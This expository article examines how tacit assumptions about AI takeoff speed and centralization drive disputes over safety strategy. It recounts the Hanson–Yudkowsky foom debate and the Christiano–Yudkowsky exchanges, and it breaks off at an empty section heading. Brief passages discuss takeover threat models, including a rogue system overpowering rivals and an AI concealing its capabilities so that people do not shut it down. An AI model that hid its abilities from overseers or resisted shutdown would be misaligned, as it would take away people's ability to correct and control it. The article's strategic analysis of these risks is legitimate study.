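# How Unstated Assumptions about AI Takeoff Speed and Centralization Shape Disputes over Safety Strategy

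## Takeoff speed, centralization and openness, and why strategy depends on them

AI safety strategy is the study of what people should do now to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Much of it depends on forecasts about the *AI takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed a takeoff, and researchers disagree about how long it would last, which projects would go through it and who could get hold of the systems involved. They also disagree about whether one careful project should stay ahead of its rivals or there should be many projects so that none dominates, and about whether developers should publish their models or guard them. They are often about equally afraid of the technology, and one common explanation for their conflicting advice is that they assume different takeoffs without saying so.

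*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI improves once it nears human level. *Centralization* is the concentration of advanced AI development or control among a few actors. Forecasters call an outcome *unipolar* if one actor holds the decisive share of power after takeoff, and *multipolar* if several actors share power. *Openness* is about access to AI, and its usual form is *open weights*, in which a developer releases a model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that anyone can download, run and change the model.

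Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* traces many disputes over AI policy to unstated assumptions about facts like these. Two forecasts from 2023 show how far apart such assumptions can be. In October, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gave a 15% chance that an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of the sun's energy output, would exist by 2030. Two months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed that advanced AI would raise annual US growth by a quarter to half a percentage point. People who want the same things can disagree about whether a law is prudent or bizarre because they accept different forecasts. The article acknowledges that some of these disputes are about values, and suggests that some people may pick the forecast that suits the regulation they would like.

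Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argues that disagreement about AI risk comes mostly from different expectations about takeoff speed. Today, even people who doubt that AI could kill everyone often expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the intellectual work people do, within ten years. Cotra thinks they differ from people who are worried in what they expect to happen next. Cotra asks how many years' worth of human-paced progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each year once AI can do all their scientists' thinking. On the fast view, AI software improves itself for some months and then delivers centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical work behind its own production, and the change takes years. Many skeptics expect no takeoff at all.

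### What "takeoff speed" runs together

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the terms for discussing takeoff speed in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine matches an ordinary adult's general ability to when it reaches strong superintelligence, far above the combined ability of all humanity. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Later discussions often drop the moderate class and use *fast takeoff* for one that lasts hours to months and *slow takeoff* for one that lasts years to decades.

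Bostrom's argument for speed rests on a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first the effort comes from outside the system. Bostrom calls the point at which most of it starts to come from the system itself the crossover, and after that each gain adds to the effort behind the next. In one of his illustrations, constant outside effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, because the system gets easier to improve as it grows. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 18 months. The reading group's organizer was unpersuaded, because many technologies attract money and attention without any one project supplying as much of its own inputs as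 the rest of the world does.

In 2020 Matthew Barnett compiled a catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, after finding that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something different from what he had assumed. The definitions concern how long takeoff lasts, whether it involves a jump, and whether it happens in one place. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* divides the subject into four parts, and separates whether AI's improvement of AI would be self-reinforcing from whether a jump would come even without such a loop.

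Estimates of how long takeoff will last depend on the starting point. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson modeled takeoff in terms of computing power and estimated the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. Davidson gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and about an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. When the same forecast is measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development, the probabilities fall to about 30% and 70%. They are lower because Davidson expects AI to take over AI research before the wider economy, so the measured period starts earlier and includes more of the slow progress.

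A takeoff can be fast without a *discontinuity*. Barnett uses the researcher Katja Grace's definition of that term, which is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is measured in years of ordinary progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous. Some people say "slow" when they mean "smooth". According to *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, this has led to a lot of wasted argument, and a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time because AI would be helping to build better AI from early on. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of a technical report on AGI safety, assumes no large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow continuously,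 but says that progress could still accelerate enough to leave very little time to react.

Barnett's catalogue also separates local takeoffs from global ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pictured a single system quickly becoming too powerful for the world to control, while the economist Robin Hanson expected improvement to spread across many projects. Other definitions are based on economic growth. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in one year.

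### Why the assumptions travel together, and how they separate

Takeoff speed affects centralization because it affects how large a lead one project can gain. Bostrom reasoned that if takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another starts. It may then hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority in technology and other means to dominate the world. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects can go through it at the same time. Openness makes a lead harder to keep, because followers can copy published work. So people who expect a sudden takeoff tend to picture one secretive project, while those who expect a gradual one tend to picture many projects, with much of their work leaked or shared freely.

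Hanson's forecast breaks the pattern because it is both fast and multipolar. As Barnett describes it, Hanson thinks AI could double world output in a matter of months without any single project, or even a small group of projects, outstripping the rest. Hanson has in mind whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. A commenter on Barnett's catalogue found competition of this general kind the most worrying prospect, because rival systems would have strong reasons to improve quickly and might put all available resources into competing, leaving little for people.

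A slow takeoff can also end unipolar. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued by analogy to historical cases that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage, though he warned that this was at best one argument among many. Bostrom's arithmetic shows how this might happen. If a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, a leader that starts six months ahead finishes while its rival is still three months short of the crossover. If every period is five times longer, the takeoff lasts five years, the lead is thirty months, and the leader finishes while its rival is fifteen months short. Leads of that length have occurred. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, Bostrom puts the gap between the leader and the nearest follower at between one and sixty months. Politics could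 also produce a unipolar outcome, because a slow takeoff gives a government time to nationalize the leading company, or a group of states time to merge their efforts.

Openness can also vary independently of centralization. Several companies could each keep a powerful model secret, which would make a closed but multipolar world. And open weights can coexist with concentrated power, because people may be free to download a model but lack the computers to run a million copies of it.

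### How each assumption changes priorities

Takeoff speed determines how much warning people get. Bostrom argues that a slow takeoff would give states time to negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them, and would let people try one approach after another. If the change took months, they would have to rely on existing institutions, and if it took hours, everything would depend on preparations already made. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that work on institutions has to begin early, since very rapid progress would leave no time for slow trial and error.

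OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, is unusual in stating its assumption about takeoff alongside its policy. OpenAI wrote that it used to view AGI as a discontinuous moment, in which case safety lessons come from treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Its example was its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, where the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he thinks the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the iterative philosophy. In *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and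 alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, asked what "continuous" meant and called the messaging about pace confusing. The question is fair, because a continuous takeoff can still be over in months.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later example of this policy in practice. A model for long-running tasks, in limited internal use, failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, restored limited access, and concluded that the experience reinforced the case for iterative deployment. That conclusion holds for failures that people can notice and survive. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* raises the worry that, when progress is gradual, researchers may take each small step without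 reassessing the risk, whereas a plainly dangerous leap might have made them stop.

Beliefs about takeoff speed can even reverse the advice on whether to hurry. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument for hurrying, which is that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one and more likely if AGI comes soon. Time during takeoff is also worth more than time before it, on this argument, so it makes sense to give up some time now to gain some later. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff whenever AGI arrives would expect hurrying to lose time now without gaining any later.

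Centralization determines whom safety advocates have to persuade. If one project will lead by a wide margin, a few executives and engineers, and whichever government backs them, will make nearly all the decisions. If many projects stay close together, one company's caution achieves little, and advocates need to persuade regulators, rival firms and foreign states. Takeoff speed also affects strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Second Thoughts, argued that a three-month lead could be enough to win, which would make any agreement to slow down unstable. He wanted the United States and its allies to race first and negotiate from strength. The policy proposal *A Narrow Path* calls for an international oversight system, on the grounds that development by one country alone could provoke the others.

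Takeoff speed and centralization also affect what people need to control. If a single project is moving fast, they mainly need to control one system's goals and the security around it, because a thief who copies the model may end the project's lead. If there are many projects, attention shifts to the supply of advanced chips and to common safety rules. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so people have to protect whatever a misused model might attack, such as computer networks. Second Thoughts ties the danger of wide access to the balance between attack and defense. If defense has the advantage, each country can protect itself and a multipolar world should be stable, but if attack has the advantage, one misused or rogue system might overpower all its rivals.

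Some precautions don't require prior agreement on takeoff speed because they are triggered by evidence. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson urged AI companies to watch for signs that AI is accelerating AI research, for instance by tracking the pace of software progress and testing whether models can complete hard research tasks alone. Davidson wanted outside oversight and strong information security in place by the time such signs appeared.

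### An illustration with numbers

A modest difference in forecasts can produce opposite recommendations. Suppose a funder must choose between technical safety research now and building institutions such as regulators and treaties. The values in this table are illustrative.

| | If takeoff is sudden | If takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research now | 10 | 4 |
| Building institutions | 2 | 9 |

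Let *p* be the probability of a sudden takeoff. The expected value of research is 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*. The expected value of institutions is 2*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 − 7*p*. Research has the higher expected value when *p* is above 5/13, about 38%. A funder who puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30% gets 5.8 for research and 6.9 for institutions, and so funds institutions. A funder who puts it at 50% gets 7.0 for research and 5.5 for institutions, and so funds research. They choose differently even though they agree on every number in the table and neither thinks a sudden takeoff is more likely than not.

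Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a real question, how much to plan for AGI arriving soon. It multiplies each scenario's probability by its leverage, meaning the impact a strategy could have in that scenario. Real funders can also divide their money. If each additional grant to a cause does less good than the last, the two funders would each support both causes and differ only in how they split their money.

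### Tacit assumptions and cruxes

A *tacit assumption* is a belief that a person relies on in reasoning but has not stated and may not have noticed. A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would change the person's conclusion in the dispute. The probability of a sudden takeoff is a crux for the funder who puts it at 30%, because an argument that raised it above 38% would lead the funder to reallocate the money.

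The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, built a method called double crux on this idea. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about, where both accept that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. CFAR counts finding B as progress even when neither person can settle it, because they now agree that A depends on B and can look for evidence. It concedes that it cannot fully explain how people find a double crux. *List of disagreements in AI safety* uses "crux" more strictly, to mean the smallest set of questions whose answers determine all the others, and warns that some or most of the field's disagreements might only be confusion over definitions.

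In 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described how he had misread his colleagues because he was tacitly assuming a fast takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the risk of AI seizing power never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so the people who already worry about it must do most of the research. They can work as scientists normally do, by picking a technical problem and trying to solve it. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker systems, and companies work on them for their own reasons. The people who already worry about the risk then do best to look ahead for the parts that industry will neglect. Choosing a research project therefore requires guessing who will recognize which problems, and when.

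Some of those colleagues had proposed having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, or having people use current systems to help evaluate new ones. Shlegeris had thought nobody outside the field would come up with these ideas. He later decided that companies would do the simple versions anyway, and that his colleagues were working out how far such methods could go. By then he had mostly come to expect slow takeoff, but the misunderstandings had persisted because he hadn't realized how much fast takeoff still shaped his picture of how AGI would arrive. This is one person's recollection, but it is firsthand evidence that an assumption can keep influencing someone's thinking after they stop believing it.

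John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepted the contrast between the two worlds but rejected the idea that gradual progress would make the danger obvious. Wentworth argued that developers train systems in ways that hide problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward whatever they rate highly, so flaws the raters cannot see go unpenalized. A defender of Shlegeris's position argued that Facebook users can tell the news feed is designed to get clicks, and that AI users would likewise notice when a system was slightly off. Wentworth answered that unhappy customers push a company to fix the flaws they can see, so after enough rounds only the unnoticed flaws remain. If Wentworth is right, the 9 in the table is too high, because a gradual takeoff would produce fewer alarming failures that move people to build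 institutions.

Another reply disputed the value of 4 assigned to research in a gradual takeoff. The commenter wrote that even if a slow takeoff were certain, safety research might take a year longer than the takeoff, and adding researchers cannot always make up for lost calendar time. Raising that value from 4 to 8 lowers the break-even probability to 1/9, about 11%. The funders at 30% and 50% would then both pay for research, despite disagreeing about takeoff.

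## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over a sudden, local jump in AI

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. They called such a jump "foom". In June 2011 they debated it again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and several follow-ups in more than 700 pages. "Foom" combines the claim that the improvement would be fast with the claim that it would be local, meaning confined to one project. They disagreed much more about the second claim than about the first.

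### The 2008 posts

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, whose engineers use its tools to improve those same tools. The company plans to keep the improved versions to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools have always helped people make better tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

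Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Engelbart understood very early what computer tools would look like, and his skilled team spent years working on tools for making tools. Yet the team came nowhere near displacing anyone, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do better alone.

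Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. He put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine smarter than its makers would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a smarter one, which could do the same. Yudkowsky expected this process to take weeks or hours and to produce a system that could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools.

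Yudkowsky also had to explain why the gains would stay in one machine. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective that scored the debate's predictions, quotes his explanation. AI projects in 2008 used incompatible designs, and nobody could buy a standard database of learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. An AI that found a better way to think could change its own code at once, but it would have trouble selling the change to an AI built differently, so the improvements would compound within that one AI. Hanson thought the variety was a sign of a young field. New technologies start out in many styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a design that works, after which firms can share parts and methods.

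Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the underlying theory. Hanson posted a list of conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a race outperforms the others, such as unequal resources, a few crucial design choices, leaks of information, shared standards and antitrust law. After Hanson reworded one sentence, Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own. They disagreed about how these conditions would apply to AI.

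### The evening at Jane Street

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the motion that first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky, who argued for the motion, suggested "highly centralized" versus "highly decentralized" as shorthand for the two positions.

Yudkowsky described a scenario he called, in a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement," in which a small team combines published research with some deep insights of its own and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. His main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their lines separated about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery, and their brains have almost the same areas. Yet chimpanzees do no science, so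 a modest change in brain design had apparently produced an enormous change in ability. He guessed that researchers were about ten major insights away from AI, and when Hanson asked how many an AI would need to pull ahead, Yudkowsky said one or two might be enough. He also argued from hardware speed, noting that neurons fire around 200 times a second while his laptop ran at two billion cycles a second. A machine that did what a brain does a million times faster would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds.

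Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, the vast number of particular things it knows and can do. He compared a mind to New York. Planners could build a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in the people already there and the specific things they do. Hanson also argued that the advantage of moving first has shrunk over history, mainly because information leaks more easily, and he expected the leaking to continue. The first humans displaced their rivals entirely, since other species could not copy them. Farming spread about half by farmers taking territory and half by neighbors copying and interbreeding with them. Northern Europe gained from industrializing first, but it needed trading partners, and other countries copied it.

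Partway through the debate, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was moving between claiming that no machine could be vastly more capable than a brain and claiming that such machines would come, but from many places at once. Hanson accepted that a brain-sized box could be far more powerful than a brain, and he thought machine intelligence might well make the world economy grow much faster. But he doubted that one basement project would get so far ahead of all the others, which would have fast computers too. In a summary posted a few days later, he wrote that the advantages of silicon and self-modifying code don't count as reasons to expect a local jump, because every competing team has them.

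That point removes much of Yudkowsky's case for locality but doesn't affect his case for speed. His best reply was that intelligence has a threshold. The first project to cross it would have a working mind that could keep improving itself, while everyone else still depended on human brains, which cannot be rewired to use the new insights. But as in Bostrom's arithmetic, this produces a single winner only if crossing the threshold takes less time than the gap between projects.

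An audience member asked whether a local outcome would be more likely if AI went from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability in a short time. Yudkowsky said yes. Hanson agreed only if the speed of everything else stayed the same, because a project's speed matters relative to the world around it. He gave the example of a change that takes a year in an economy that doubles every month. That economy grows about 4,000-fold in the year, so a project that became a thousand times more productive would end with about a quarter of its original share. In an economy growing by a few percent a year, a small project that did the same would multiply its share almost a thousandfold.

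Hanson conceded that evening that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on that chance, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He also described how brain emulation could produce a local jump he found believable. An emulation is useless until it is fully correct, and then it works as well as a person. If computing were already cheap when the last piece of the technology was ready, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once. Hanson considered this relatively unlikely because he expected computing still to be expensive at that point, but the example shows that he had no general objection to local jumps and would accept one where he could see a threshold. In a smaller concession, Yudkowsky admitted that real markets are too inefficient for whoever ran emulations 10% faster to capture the whole market, as Carl Shulman, a guest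 contributor in 2008, had argued they would.

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Hanson had won, though he wrote that this probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates, and the moderator called the tally "highly unscientific". The total number of votes fell from 85 to 65, so the clearest effect of the ninety-minute debate was that more people were undecided. Neither speaker changed sides, although Yudkowsky had said near the start that their disagreement was embarrassing because they both knew Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that two ideally rational people cannot both know that they disagree and go on disagreeing.

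### What each man wanted done

If one AI system is going to become far more powerful than everyone else, what happens next depends on its goals, and people have to get those goals right before they switch it on. This was why Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI. "Friendly" referred to a system's ultimate values and behavior, so an AI more powerful than anything else in the world could still be Friendly if it didn't kill people or order them around. His organization, then named the Singularity Institute and now MIRI, had been raising money to build a self-improving AI itself. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that it planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. People laughed, but he later said more seriously that he would prefer more secrecy in general, because secrecy favors local concentrations of intelligence, which made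 him feel slightly better about the outcome.

Hanson's advice in 2008 was nearly the opposite. Anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate should encourage whatever keeps competitors close together. His list included leaks, common standards, antitrust enforcement, firms that own large shares in one another, and supply chains in which one firm's success also enriches its suppliers. These are mostly ordinary tools of law and trade that an economy can adjust over time. A leaked research result would be a safeguard under Hanson's strategy but a danger under Yudkowsky's. Hanson was happy for some people to prepare for the basement scenario, but he worried that its resemblance to a Bond film plot drew attention away from other disruptive possibilities, including emulations.

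Both men eventually identified the belief on which they differed. Yudkowsky said in his closing remarks on stage that Hanson's view depended on intelligence dividing into many small pieces that different groups develop in different places. Hanson then wrote in July 2011 that the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. This is close to a double crux in CFAR's sense. They took about two and a half years to state it this compactly, and they still disagreed afterward because they had only indirect evidence and interpreted it differently.

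Other assumptions got much less attention. A basement project is possible only if AI needs little hardware. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. On stage he touched on this only in passing, when he said he was not very afraid of government projects because he didn't think more people or computers would be enough to solve AI. The speakers also hardly discussed whether dispersed power would be safe, though they examined closely whether power would be concentrated. Hanson's strategy depends on AIs obeying the law and continuing to trade with people. He told a questioner that nearly all software is "socially compliant" and that people are relatively safe as long as it stays that way, but neither speaker pursued the point. Yudkowsky remarked only at the very end that even a decentralized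 takeoff might leave behind everyone with a biological brain.

Hanson and Yudkowsky may also have disagreed about which futures are acceptable, and agreeing about takeoff would not resolve that. Commenters on the 2023 retrospective noted that Hanson is fairly content with futures in which AI eventually replaces humanity, which Yudkowsky and many others would count as doom.

Observers tended to treat speed and centralization as one question, though Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun to separate them. When the book came out, a post at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on the grounds that a superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner". Hanson did expect decentralization, but he thought growth could be very rapid. Years later, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated separately whether progress would be gradual or sudden.

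### How the predictions aged

During the debate, both men made predictions that could be checked against later events. In the 2023 retrospective, the reviewer drew only on the debate book to avoid picking just the flattering predictions. The reviewer mostly kept to those that the men had affirmed more than once and on which strong evidence had since emerged, and asked whose readers would have been more surprised by the fifteen years after the debate.

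| Yudkowsky's position | Verdict | Reviewer's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, is a poor route to AI | Yudkowsky | Leading systems have no need of it |
| AI will arrive before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI is well on its way, but both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Designs converged on neural networks, and engineers reuse parts of one model in another |
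| Improving one AI project will not help others much | Hanson | A better version of the transformer, now the standard design, helps with text, speech and images |
| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson | Progress since 2012 has depended on huge increases in computing |
| Human knowledge matters little beside the right design | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing |
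| Simple designs will generalize widely | Unclear | Yudkowsky later took credit for this, but the book does not clearly contain it |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The reviewer also credited Hanson's habit of relying on economic ideas that had already made successful predictions, whereas Yudkowsky had reasoned from new theories about evolution and brains.

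Some commenters would have reversed the third and fourth verdicts. They pointed out that developers usually train a new large language model from scratch, and that averaging the weights of two models works only if the models share their early training. One commenter argued that the self-improvements Yudkowsky had in mind correspond to a model's learned weights, and that when one language model learns to reason better, no other model benefits. Another answered that hobbyists were already passing abilities from GPT-4 to smaller models by training them on its outputs. Such copying doesn't require a shared design and is the sort of leak Hanson expected.

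A more basic objection is that these predictions do not test the main claim. One commenter would have postponed judgment on most of them because Yudkowsky expected a great deal to change before the intelligence explosion. The scoring covers years in which human researchers wrote the code, published much of it and borrowed from each other. Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once a machine can do that work without them. A field can share freely until that point and then stop. The result on computing power is harder to dismiss. If AI takes enormous amounts of hardware, a small hidden team cannot build it, whatever happens later. But expensive hardware also keeps most competitors out, so this result does little to support Hanson's picture of gains spread across an economy.

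More recent evidence is also mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, estimated that a person working full time would need about 4,000 years to do that much thinking. That speed resembles what Yudkowsky described at Jane Street, but the agents ran on more hardware than would fit in a basement.

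### Hanson's restatement, and a second panel

More than a decade after the Jane Street debate, Hanson defended his position in a two-hour debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He now put even more weight on how innovations spread. He argued that humans had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before their growth accelerated, so the change must have come from culture, which lets people copy and accumulate each other's ideas. In his view, growth depends on both invention and diffusion, and diffusion usually matters more. He added that small parts of the world rarely grow much faster than the whole for long, so the safest forecast is that the whole world will speed up together. He also thought AI might take a century to replace most human work. He tracked the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people, and wanted a convincing theory before he would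 track anything else.

Shapira tracked how many kinds of problem AI could solve, and how well, and saw rapid progress. He also argued from Hanson's own model that if diffusion is the bottleneck, a single AI with more computing power than humanity has brainpower would hardly face it, because its discoveries would only have to travel from one part of the system to another. This is a good argument about what such an AI could do, but it assumes that one system already holds most of the world's thinking capacity, and Hanson has been asking since 2008 how any system would get there. Shapira said he wanted to find the crux rather than to win, and he located it in Hanson's belief that culture is as fundamental a force as natural selection or the brain, a belief Hanson did not give up.

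Jane Street planned to return to the subject in October 2026 with a San Francisco panel of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla. Patel announced that Ron Minsky would host it and presented it as a successor to the 2011 debate. No recording or account of the panel seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place or where its members disagreed. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together in November. They disagreed mainly about how likely a software-only intelligence explosion was, meaning one driven by better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of hardware.

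## Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual or sudden progress, and their wager

After Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent on takeoff was Paul Christiano, who expected powerful AI to come from the machine learning that companies were already doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano took over from Hanson as the leading gradualist partly because machine learning had advanced so much faster than the brain emulation Hanson had in mind. In a 2018 post, Christiano stated his gradualism as a prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, and over a complete eight-year interval before it first doubled within two.

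### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

World output currently doubles about every 25 years. Converting doubling times into annual growth rates shows what Christiano was calling slow.

| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore includes a period in which the world economy grows more than six times as fast as it does now. It can also be over quickly. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the four-year, two-year and one-year doublings take seven years in total, and output grows eightfold. If the pattern could continue, all later doublings would fit into one more year.

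Christiano intended "fast takeoff" to mean growth more abrupt than any in the historical record. A commenter pointed out that the research group AI Impacts had found two precedents in a long-run series of world output, both around the time of the agricultural revolution. Each time, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted the correction, though he distrusted the early data, and said that a fast takeoff would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

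"Slow" misled people because they heard it as "far off" or "calm". Christiano added to the confusion because he seemed to believe both that AGI was fairly distant and that progress toward it would be smooth, and readers conflated the two. The 2024 essay that called "slow takeoff" a terrible term proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. One commenter objected that these words leave out duration. For example, if scaling up today's methods is enough to reach superintelligence, and superintelligence needs only about three times as much computing as the first AI able to transform the economy, the two systems might arrive a year apart.

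The same commenter saw a problem with measuring takeoff by world output at all. If AGI comes soon and AI systems improve their own software quickly, they could become far more capable than people before world output grows by even 25% a year. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if their capabilities had risen smoothly.

### The conversations of late 2021

On September 14, 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky met on a Discord server to work out where they disagreed. Ajeya Cotra, Rob Bensinger, Richard Ngo, Carl Shulman and others joined the discussion, which continued into November. MIRI published the transcripts.

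Christiano's central argument was that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make, so if many people want the thing and the worse version is nearly as good, somebody will make the worse version first. AI a little short of transformative would still be very valuable, so companies would build it and it would show up in the economy. Yudkowsky thought that some inventions have no useful worse version. The Wright brothers did not improve on a plane that flew slightly less well, and no earlier bomb had most of the power of a nuclear weapon.

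Yudkowsky's favorite case was again humans and chimpanzees. According to Astral Codex Ten, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second produced a species that took over the world. Christiano admitted that the example was awkward for him, but answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large improvement could go unused until selection happened to reach it. AI companies, he argued, do select for usefulness and would not leave such an improvement unused. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It had selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He granted that deliberately aiming for generality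 should change the shape of the curve, but he did not see how anyone could be confident about the new shape.

They had a similar exchange about self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought that growth trends would break once AI was doing the research that produces them. Christiano agreed that AI would eventually cause runaway growth, but he argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre systems would already be speeding up progress, so the runaway phase would have a visible beginning.

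Yudkowsky also gave two reasons why economic statistics might miss that beginning. Regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years, and he said seriously that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also hide how capable it was. Either way, an outside observer would see little change and then a sudden one, even if Christiano was right that the underlying progress was gradual. This matters for strategy because a gradual takeoff only helps governments prepare if they can see it.

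Both men drew on the history of technology but favored different examples. AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, had searched 38 technological trends for jumps and found ten that it judged large and robust. Because the group had picked trends where it suspected jumps, the result did not give a base rate. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate one and got 24%, which is higher than one might expect from Christiano's story. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Bensinger objected to the whole method. He argued that what people consider impactful has no bearing on physics, so the way to predict the first nuclear bomb was to study chain reactions and ignore the first steam engine. Shah answered that nuclear weapons rested on entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump, and that he saw nothing comparable in AI. He said it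 felt close to a crux for him whether general intelligence is a different sort of thing from what neural networks do.

### Where they talked past each other

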